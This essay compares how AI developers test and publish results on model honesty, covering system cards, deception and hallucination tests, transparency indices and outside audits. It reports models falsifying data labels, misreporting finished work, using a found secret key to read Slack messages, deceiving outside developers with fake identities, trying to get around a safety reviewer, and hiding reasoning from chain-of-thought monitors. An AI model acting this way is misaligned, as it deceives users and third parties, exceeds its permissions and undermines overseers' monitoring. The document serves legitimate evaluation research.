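Researchers could study the false political answers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 closely because anyone can download those models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their flagship models, so readers depend more on what the companies publish about those models. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Google, which publishes shorter model cards, updated its card for Gemini 4 Argon on October 13.

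### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Five tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bear on honesty. Each compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by users | Any factual error, or a repeat of the flagged one | Astra fails substantially less often | OpenAI |
| Coding Deception | A misleading final report on a coding task | Sol fails four times as often | OpenAI |
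| Broken Search Tool | Not mentioning that search was unavailable | Sol fails ten times as often | OpenAI |
| Simulated office coding | Serious misbehaviour of any kind | 73 flags for Sol, 34 for Astra | OpenAI |
| Simulated research | Falsifying data labels | 36% of runs for Sol, 0.17% for Astra | Apollo Research |

Instead of quiz questions, the first test uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details from them. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of responses with any factual error, while Artificial Analysis uses a different measure. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test concentrates on cases likely to cause errors.

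The questions come from real use, an advantage over SimpleQA, but they cover only errors that someone noticed. The selection may also favour a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each get a different 10% of questions wrong. If users flag the old model's mistakes and both models are then tested on those questions, the old one will probably repeat many of its errors, while the new one will get only about 10% wrong. The new model will look better, although the two are equally accurate. This would affect OpenAI's comparison if some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says only that they came from users of "prior models".

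A model can also make fewer errors per response by saying less. This could help explain why GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on September 22, also made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, GPT-6 Sol's responses averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for the older model. Astra's averaged 1,760, so brevity is a less likely explanation for its improvement.

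OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which lowers Astra's score to 64.7, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar adjustment to the hallucination test, such as counting errors per statement, would show how much of GPT-6 Sol's improvement came from shorter answers.

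The flagged-conversation test doesn't distinguish a correct answer from an admission of ignorance, since "I don't know" presumably contains no factual error. It is the only test in the card's hallucination section, which has no calibration curve and no separate abstention rate. The section therefore shows that Astra makes fewer false statements than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether it knows more or declines to answer more often.

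### False reports of finished work

Coding Deception measures how often a model misreports its own work. It counts final messages that make false claims about actions completed, tools available, checks run or work continuing in the background. An example of the last kind is "I'll keep monitoring the server" from a program that stops running when it sends the message.

OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit false reports from a model and left out the standing instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products. The results therefore show how the model itself tends to behave in difficult cases, and OpenAI doesn't expect the rates to match those in normal use. The test compares the model's final message with what the model did, so unlike MASK, it doesn't need to establish what the model believes about the world.

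In the simpler Broken Search Tool test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool isn't working. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. For example, a user might ask for today's exchange rate and receive a figure from the model's memory with no warning that it is old. The figure might be right, so a failure isn't necessarily a lie, but the user would wrongly assume the model had looked it up.

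OpenAI's description doesn't mention a control in which search works. If there was none, a model that always complained could get a perfect score, as it could on Alibaba's test of false premises.

The ratios are good evidence that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks. But without a starting rate, users can't use them to estimate how often to expect a false report. OpenAI ran both tests at the models' maximum reasoning effort, so the ratios may differ at faster settings.

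### What the model's reasoning reveals

OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave when used inside the company. It took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, cut each conversation off at a certain point and had both models write the next turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then checked for misbehaviour and rated it from 0 to 4.

The serious flags, at level 3 or above, mostly concern conduct rather than honesty. In one case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. OpenAI gives "overstating confidence or overclaiming success" as examples of mild misbehaviour, so most honesty problems probably fall in levels 1 and 2. The monitor raised flags at these levels in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these flags also cover faults unrelated to honesty.

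OpenAI reports fewer flags for deception and for "concealed uncertainty". The second category is the closest thing to calibration in the card's alignment section. It should catch an agent that reports a problem as fixed while doubting that its repair works. Moonshot's penalty on hedging, by contrast, encourages a model to conceal such doubts.

The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This weakens the comparison, because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often, the share of serious misbehaviour that the monitor caught would have to be about 53% lower for Astra to produce 34 flags instead of 73. Such a drop is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since OpenAI says highly destructive actions are usually recognizable without the reasoning.

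The mild flags are less certain, because a 30% drop in the monitor's detection rate would be enough to explain them. An overconfident report can be a deliberate falsehood or an honest mistake, and a monitor that can't see the reasoning may not be able to tell which.

In another experiment, OpenAI told models to reason in certain ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI also asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

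A tester who looks for lies by comparing a model's reasoning with its answer would learn nothing if the reasoning only described a mug. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning, such as making a false statement about a simple fact.

Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often that OpenAI might be testing it, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks, at 57% instead of 53%. But this check only removes cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test.

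### Outside tests of Astra

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 46%, still far above Astra's.

Apollo then explained in the prompt how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate it would have produced about 34, so the explanation almost certainly changed its behaviour. However, when Apollo asked follow-up questions about earlier falsifications, Astra sometimes deceived a human by repeating the false claims or withholding a correction, though this was rare.

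Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about how aligned the model is, because Apollo had little time and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. This happened in 41.1% of samples at Astra's second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. The same caution applies to Kimi K3, which also often recognized that it was being tested.

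The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects to get further, and its methods included using fake identities to deceive the projects' developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly.

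Here the model deceived strangers instead of its user, though it often tried to ask the user for permission first. An agent that lies to other people while doing the job could therefore still pass both of OpenAI's deception tests, which cover only the final message to the user. The institute couldn't determine how much Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that the environment was simulated.

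### Anthropic's behavioural audit

Anthropic combines many of its tests in one large audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the audit puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios and that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000 and says Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

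The overall ranking covers many kinds of conduct. Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside its limits or take steps that are hard to undo, but a model could improve in those ways without becoming more truthful. Judging honesty therefore requires the separate scores for deception and sycophancy.

Anthropic has also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are particularly useful for testing honesty because any claim of success is false, and the tester can tell without inspecting the work. Similarly, DeepSeek trained a model on proofs the model couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting the flaws in them.

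Anthropic is more specific about Claude Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models. In its safety assessment, it reports that hallucination and sycophancy are both "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. This summary doesn't include the size of the change.

It also qualifies the improvement by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, apparently the opposite fault from sycophancy, such as criticizing a good business plan. Tracking both is sensible because training against flattery can produce needless criticism, which would look like progress if only sycophancy were measured. Moonshot's published rule against opening with praise has no counterpart for needless criticism.

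Sonnet 5 is also less aligned than Anthropic's more capable recent models, so a good audit result for Opus 5.5 doesn't apply to every Claude model.

The abstract of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, already lists tests of honesty and investigations of sycophancy and of whether the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic has therefore assessed sycophancy in at least two generations of models, though the abstract doesn't show whether it kept the same questions.

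Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also covers political answers, while the main results for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 include no score for them. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. An even-handed answer can still mislead if it gives a false claim and its refutation equal weight. The score could reveal that a model favours one party, but not necessarily that it omits the same embarrassing fact about both.

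The outside testing of Opus 5.5 supports its honesty less than the announcement might suggest. Anthropic names two external evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, used five tasks over ten business days to test whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR wasn't paid, and it wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR states that the summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so this work, however independent, can't confirm the results of the behavioural audit.

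### Google's shorter cards

Google documents more models but in less depth. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" and lists 16 for Gemini models with dates in 2026, including speech and image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the cards are meant to give essential information on a model's limitations, the measures taken against them and its safety performance.

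Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in Artificial Analysis's November 1 ranking, which is based on an independent test of knowledge and restraint. The list has no separate entry for Carbon, although the latest card on it is dated November 5. The card for Gemini 4 Argon may cover both models. If it doesn't, Carbon has no card on the list.

Google reports its work on severe risks in a second document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

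This scheme covers only part of honesty. Deception could count as manipulation or misalignment if the stakes are high enough. But manipulation doesn't require false statements, and an agent that wrongly claims to have run a test may not be trying to manipulate anyone. Everyday hallucination and sycophancy fall outside all four domains, so Google would have to report them in the model card, where there is less room.

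In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, complained that Google's account of Gemini 3 Pro was brief and often described a test without giving the result. He contrasted it with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5, but found that Anthropic also withheld several results. The length of a report is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it discloses.

The timing of Google's reports has also drawn criticism. In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. One governance expert objected that a version adapted for coding, for example, can behave quite differently from the original model. Around the same time, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

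Google has contributed more to the measurement of honesty through research papers. Its researchers produced SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS tests.

### Seven developers compared

The table classifies one document for each developer and property. "Measured" means the developer tested the property. "Method only" means the developer described how it trained for the property, and "claim only" means it reported an improvement without a test that others could identify. "Not found" applies only to the part of the document named in the cell. A dash means there is no entry, which is not evidence that the developer never ran a test.

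| Developer | Factual accuracy | Faithfulness to a text | Calibration or abstention | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Measured (V4 report) | Claim only (R1-0528 release note) | Not found (R1 main results) | Not found (R1 main results) | Method only (DeepSeekMath-V2) |
| Alibaba | Measured (Chinese SimpleQA) | Method only (Qwen3 report) | Measured, abstention only (Chinese SimpleQA) | Measured, false premises only (Qwen3 report) | Not found (Qwen3 main results) |
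| Zhipu | Method only (GLM-5 report) | Not found (GLM-5 headline results) | Not found (GLM-5 headline results) | Not found (GLM-5 headline results) | Method only, on reward hacking (GLM-5 report) |
| Moonshot | Measured (Kimi K2 report) | Measured (Kimi K2 report) | Measured, on images (WorldVQA) | Method only (Kimi K2 report) | Method only (Kimi K2 report) |
| Anthropic | Measured (Sonnet 5 assessment) | – | – | Measured (Sonnet 5 assessment) | Measured, as "honesty" (Opus 4.5 card) |
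| OpenAI | Measured (Astra card) | Not found (Astra hallucination section) | Measured, concealed uncertainty only (Astra card) | Not found (Astra hallucination and alignment sections) | Measured (Astra card) |
| Google DeepMind | Measured (SimpleQA Verified) | Measured (FACTS) | Measured, abstention only (SimpleQA Verified) | Not found (risk domains of the safety framework) | Method only (Gemini 3 Pro framework report) |

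Anthropic's entry for deception is the least certain, because the abstract of the Opus 4.5 card mentions tests of "honesty" without dividing them into the properties used here. Three of Google's five entries come from research papers, so its row would have only two entries if it were limited to model cards and safety reports.

The clearest difference is in the last column, where OpenAI publishes rates of deception, while DeepSeek and Moonshot describe training meant to reduce it. OpenAI also included Apollo's doubts about the value of its own results. None of the four Chinese developers' disclosures described so far includes an outside test of deception.

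The difference between American and Chinese labs is less clear for sycophancy. Anthropic tracks it from one model to the next, but OpenAI's sections on hallucination and alignment have no separate test of it. Alibaba measured one form of it with false-premise questions. In the calibration column, only Moonshot's work on images compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

### Where the Chinese developers disclose more

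DeepSeek and Moonshot reveal more than OpenAI about how they reward honesty. OpenAI says it uses varied examples to teach its models to apply its Model Spec, a document on how they should behave. It also says it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training. In those passages, it doesn't say how large the penalty is or how a judge recognizes cheating. DeepSeek published the reward formula for DeepSeekMath-V2, and Moonshot published part of K2's rubric.

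OpenAI shows that false reports became rarer but not which reward was responsible, while DeepSeek describes its reward in enough detail to copy but doesn't report how much it reduced false claims. Publishing both the reward and its measured effect would let others check whether the method works.

The Chinese reports also compare models from different companies, as DeepSeek does for factual recall and Moonshot does for faithfulness. OpenAI compares Astra with its own earlier models on Coding Deception and Broken Search Tool, so those results can't show how often Claude or Kimi misreports its work.

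Downloadable weights matter most for research on deception. Casademunt and colleagues needed them to show that Qwen3 had learned facts that its answers denied. Only OpenAI, or someone it invites, could run such an experiment on Astra. Even Apollo, which OpenAI invited, could see Astra's reasoning for only two days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use GPT-5.5 in its comparison of test awareness. Researchers with open weights have no deadline and can read all the reasoning. But the Chinese developers are losing this advantage because they released most of their newest flagship models without weights.

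### Limits of the American figures

OpenAI revised several alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the card, including both deception tests. Between the first and second versions, the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer rose from 5% to 7.3%, and the share in which it attacked a forbidden target rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. These changes are modest, but a reader who compared GPT-5.6 Sol's original figures with a newer model's results on the revised tests could mistake the effect of the revision for progress or decline.

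The same problem arises within the card. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Coding Deception was four times Astra's on the original version and nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's on the revised one. These ratios can't be combined to show that GPT-6 Sol misreports its work about half as often as Astra, because they come from different versions of the test. OpenAI therefore retested Astra on the revised version, and only the scores from that version support a comparison between the two models.

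OpenAI discloses such changes. It keeps a dated log of revisions at the top of the card, and on September 22 it recorded that a wrong setting had affected Astra's HealthBench scores. It also warns against comparing its current safety results with those in older cards, because the questions and graders change. The cards therefore don't form a continuous record of whether the models are becoming more honest.

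OpenAI wrote the test with the safety reviewer after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained directly on it. But outsiders can't check such in-house tests, and the company launching the model also chooses the test, runs it and decides when to revise it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each report that their newest model is better than its predecessors, but this doesn't help much in choosing between the two companies' models. For example, a company that cut false reports from 40% to 20% could announce a larger improvement than one that cut them from 4% to 3%, even though its model would still be less honest.

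OpenAI's Broken Search Tool test could overcome this limitation with little effort, because it requires no access to a model's weights or reasoning. A tester could write a few hundred questions that require current information, give all seven companies' models a search tool that returns an error, and count the answers that don't mention the error. Repeating the questions with a working tool would identify any model that reports an error even when the search works.

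## Whether silence in a report means neglect

In the comparison of seven developers, most of the cells without a measured result belong to the Chinese companies, and Zhipu's row has no measured results. Inferring from these gaps that the companies care little whether their models are honest requires an assumption about what companies publish, and the evidence for that assumption is poor.

### The argument from silence

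The reasoning has three steps:

1. A developer that measured its model's honesty would publish the result.
2. The reports of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot contain few such results.
3. These developers therefore measured little.

A developer that didn't measure honesty may still have worked on it, so a lack of measurements doesn't prove neglect. Zhipu, for example, rewarded GLM-5 for factual correctness but didn't publish how much the reward helped. The reports contain few results on calibration, sycophancy and deception, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both report results on factual recall. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether developers publish what they measure.

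Historians use the term "argument from silence" for a conclusion drawn from what a source leaves out. Most of the Great Wall that tourists visit today dates from after Marco Polo's death, so he had a good reason not to mention it in his book on China. Some readers have still concluded from the omission that he never went there.

How strongly silence suggests neglect depends on the developer's publishing habits. Let *m* be the chance, before we read the report, that the developer measured calibration, and let *p* be the chance that it would publish the result if it had. If the report is silent, the chance that the developer measured calibration falls to *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *mp*). The table assumes that *m* is 50%.

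| Chance of publishing a result | Chance that the developer measured calibration, after a silent report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |

Silence in a report is always some evidence that the developer didn't measure something, but it is very weak evidence if the developer doesn't publish most of its results.

The chance that a developer measured a property without reporting it also depends on the property. A developer that publishes its accuracy on SimpleQA has normally counted the declined answers too. Measuring calibration requires a separate step, in which the model states its confidence, and tests of sycophancy or deception need their own prompts. A missing abstention rate is therefore more likely than a missing calibration curve to be a result that the developer had but didn't publish.

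### How often companies publish what they know

The best evidence on publishing habits comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other American universities score AI companies on 100 disclosure indicators. For the 2024 edition, they asked companies to submit reports about themselves instead of relying on what was already public. The companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Some of it was minor, such as a clarification that a company didn't use human labour to create training data. But the companies presumably already had most of this information and hadn't published it until they were asked.

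Companies also stop publishing information they must still have. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it almost certainly still knows how much computing power it uses.

Neither example concerns honesty, and the 2024 edition included no Chinese company. Zhipu is a closer case. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent a survey to nine AI companies and included the answers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu replied that it had released the same version of its flagship model that went through its final round of safety evaluations. It had therefore run such evaluations, but the institute found no details of them in the documentation for GLM-5.

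Zhipu also appears to have ticked "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy" when asked about deliberately training a model to excel at dangerous tasks, which developers do to find out how harmful it could become. (A deceptively aligned model only pretends to share its developer's aims.) If that answer is accurate, Zhipu has studied something close to deception, although *GLM-5* doesn't measure how often the model lies. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' answers and has to assume they are true. Even so, Zhipu's replies are a direct reason to doubt that developers publish every test they run.

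### Other reasons for a missing result

A technical report is for engineers, so it may leave out tests that don't help anyone build a model. This is a reasonable explanation for a missing safety chapter but a weaker one for a missing abstention rate, because an engineer who builds a product on a model needs to know how often it guesses.

Developers also publish work on honesty in separate papers. DeepSeek describes a reward for honest self-assessment in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Moonshot's work on WorldVQA found overconfidence, and a group at Alibaba published abstention rates in *Chinese SimpleQA*. Someone who read only the reports on the flagship models would miss all three. However, DeepSeekMath-V2 is a specialist model, and *Chinese SimpleQA* covers models from 2024. These papers show that the companies know how to measure honesty, but they don't give customers figures for the models now on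 sale.

Some results may go to regulators instead of the public. Chinese rules require providers to file information about their algorithms and assess a service's security before releasing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a recommended national standard sets out how to do these assessments, and providers treat it as compulsory. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with the authorities through these filings and assessments.

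The filings are more likely to cover some aspects of honesty than others. The rules include requirements on when a model should refuse, so a company may well hold unpublished figures on refusals, including political ones. The rules on generative AI also call for more accurate content, which could lead companies to test factual accuracy. Tests of deception are less likely to appear, because no binding national rule explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deceptive behaviour among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its article on evaluation covers only cyberattacks.

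Commercial motives also affect what companies disclose. The three most transparent companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose considerably more than those that serve consumers or both. A bank's lawyers may demand documents before they approve a purchase, whereas someone who downloads a free chatbot seldom asks for any. If this explains the difference, companies publish what their customers require, and a report with little detail may reflect those requirements more than the quality of the company's research.

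A company may also think its work isn't ready to publish. Zhipu told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and controllable, but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. The plan concerned future systems rather than hallucination, but this is a rare case of a Chinese developer explaining why it left something unpublished.

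Political caution is harder to document. A company that published how often its model repeats the official line could get into trouble at home if the figure was low and lose customers abroad if it was high. That would be a strong motive to publish nothing about political filtering, but it can't explain why the same company publishes no calibration curve for chemistry questions.

### DeepSeek's documents on V4

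The table of contents of DeepSeek's V4 report lists six chapters and two appendices, but no safety section. The chapters cover the model's architecture, the computing infrastructure and the stages of training. DeepSeek also tested V4 on Chinese writing, web search and office work, and it reported several scores for factual recall. Those scores appear among the ordinary benchmarks, so a reader who searched the headings for "safety" would miss them.

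DeepSeek published R1's refusal rates on questions about dangerous or immoral conduct, so the missing section in the V4 report doesn't mean the company had no such safety test. It may have repeated the test on V4 and left out the result, or it may not have repeated it. Either way, refusal rates would have shown little about whether V4 tells the truth.

DeepSeek also publishes results that make it look worse than its rivals. It ranks V4-Pro behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual knowledge and estimates that the model trails the leading models by three to six months. But admitting that a model lies is more embarrassing than admitting that it is a few months behind, so DeepSeek's candour about ability is only weak evidence that it would be as candid about honesty.

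Three days after the launch, DeepSeek (2026) published a separate model card for V4. The eight-page card covers the architecture, the licence, the intended uses and the training data, but contains no evaluation results. DeepSeek describes V4 as suitable for everyday uses such as answering questions, but the card has no warning that the answers may be false.

The card's layout explains much of this. It has boxes for items such as "Model dependencies" and "Required hardware", much like the model documentation form that accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On the EU's form, a provider describes the model's design, size, licence, uses and data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. DeepSeek's card leaves out computing power and energy. The form describes the product rather than recording its test scores, so a company could complete it properly without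 mentioning hallucination.

The card therefore provides almost no evidence about what DeepSeek measured. In the notation used above, *p* is close to zero, because DeepSeek probably wouldn't have put a calibration result in such a document even if it had one. One can still criticize the card for failing to warn users. Google's cards are short too, but Google at least says they should cover a model's limitations.

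The section on data has a similar gap. DeepSeek explains that it trains the model on pairs of questions and answers, which its research team produces and which may draw in small part on what users type. It doesn't say whether any of those answers admit ignorance. A few more sentences could have covered this, and an outsider who finds that V4 guesses too readily would want to know.

DeepSeek most likely counted the questions V4 declined to answer in its recall tests but didn't publish the count. It probably didn't measure calibration at all, because V4 would have had to state its confidence and nothing in DeepSeek's published method required that. Of the two omissions, only the one on calibration comes close to neglect.

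### How outside assessors grade the companies

Two indices grade some of the four developers on their disclosure or safety practices. Neither covers Moonshot.

| Developer | Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D−) |
| Zhipu | Not scored | 0.88 (D−) |
| Moonshot | Not scored | Not graded |
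| Highest score | 95 (IBM) | 2.66, C+ (Anthropic) |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 41, so both Chinese companies were below average. Its 100 indicators range from the resources used to build a model to the model's effects on society. Thirty-four cover those resources, including 12 on how the company acquired its data and nine on computing power. A company could get a respectable score without testing for honesty, and publishing a complete set of honesty results would barely raise its score.

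The scores also depend on whether companies cooperated. Seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers compiled the reports on DeepSeek and Alibaba. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so some of the gap between DeepSeek and IBM may come from IBM's willingness to prepare one. The DeepSeek and Alibaba models assessed are also old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists them as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

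For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to June 3, 2026, and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The experts graded companies in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute also gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American disclosure habits.

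All three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The experts relied mainly on what companies had published and gave a failing grade when they found nothing. The index is therefore not independent evidence that silence means neglect, because the experts had already counted silence as failure. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

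The experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Zhipu, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Neither observation is much evidence of how the companies treat an employee who raises a concern.

Another objection to some of the indicators is that a company can score badly on them and still be open about how often its models are wrong. The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey. A company can have good reasons to ignore a questionnaire from an advocacy group or to reject a ban.

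According to the index, Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The overall scores of Alibaba and Zhipu differ by only 0.01 points, far too little to rank them.

### Measuring honesty from outside

A defender of the Chinese developers could argue that the developers' silence doesn't matter much, because anyone can download the weights and run the tests. This is partly true. The AI Safety Index's grading sheets include results from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, for models from three of the four developers. The institute retrieved these results on May 15, three weeks after V4 was released.

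The table shows two of these tests. MASK measures lying under pressure, and the other measures calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions written by experts. Lower scores are better on both.

| Model | MASK | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.9 | 41.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 15.8 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.1 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 38.5 | 66.3 |
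| Grok 4.3 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 50.3 |

How much a company publishes about deception is a poor guide to whether its model lies. GLM-5.1 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic publishes far more about deception than Zhipu does. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than all three Chinese models. Zhipu may have trained GLM-5.1 to resist pressure without reporting it, or the model's good score may be a side effect of other training.

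The calibration results fit the suspicion of neglect better. The three Chinese models have larger calibration errors than the four American ones, and calibration is the property their developers have published least about. But the questions are extremely hard, and a model that gets fewer of them right has more chances to be overconfident, so weaker knowledge may explain part of the gap. Openness does not explain the American results either, since xAI tied for the lowest score in the Transparency Index and its Grok 4.3 was about as well calibrated as GPT-5.5.

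These two tests work without open weights because a tester only has to send the model questions, which is why the table includes closed models. Weights are more useful for experiments like the one that recovered withheld facts from Qwen3, and for repeating a test on exactly the same model years later. Repeating a test matters because outside results can conflict. The Anzen audit's MASK score for V4-Pro implies that the model lied on about 57% of examples, far more than the 32.6 in the table suggests. With the weights, a third tester can try to find out which part of the set-up caused the difference.

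However, the weights don't show what the model was trained on. The questions in SimpleQA have been public since 2024, and if they were in V4's training text, the model's recall score would be too high. A tester could measure recall with new questions but couldn't establish how much of the published score came from memorized answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Stanford CRFM reports that the five companies with open weights were more transparent on average than the eight without, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

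Outsiders also cannot see the tests a developer ran and discarded, or the intermediate versions of a model it trained. Anyone can measure how often Kimi K2 overstates its certainty, but only Moonshot can compare that with a version of K2 from before it penalized hedging, unless it releases one. Outsiders could not tell from the finished model's weights whether Moonshot had made that comparison and disliked the result.

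A questionnaire could resolve some of this with less effort than an experiment. For each property, developers would say whether they had measured it in their current flagship and, if so, whether they had published the result. At present, readers can't tell from a blank space in a report whether the developer didn't test a property or tested it and withheld the result. But it is hard to get companies to reply. In 2025, only 30% of the companies that the Transparency Index contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index, only Zhipu answered the survey.
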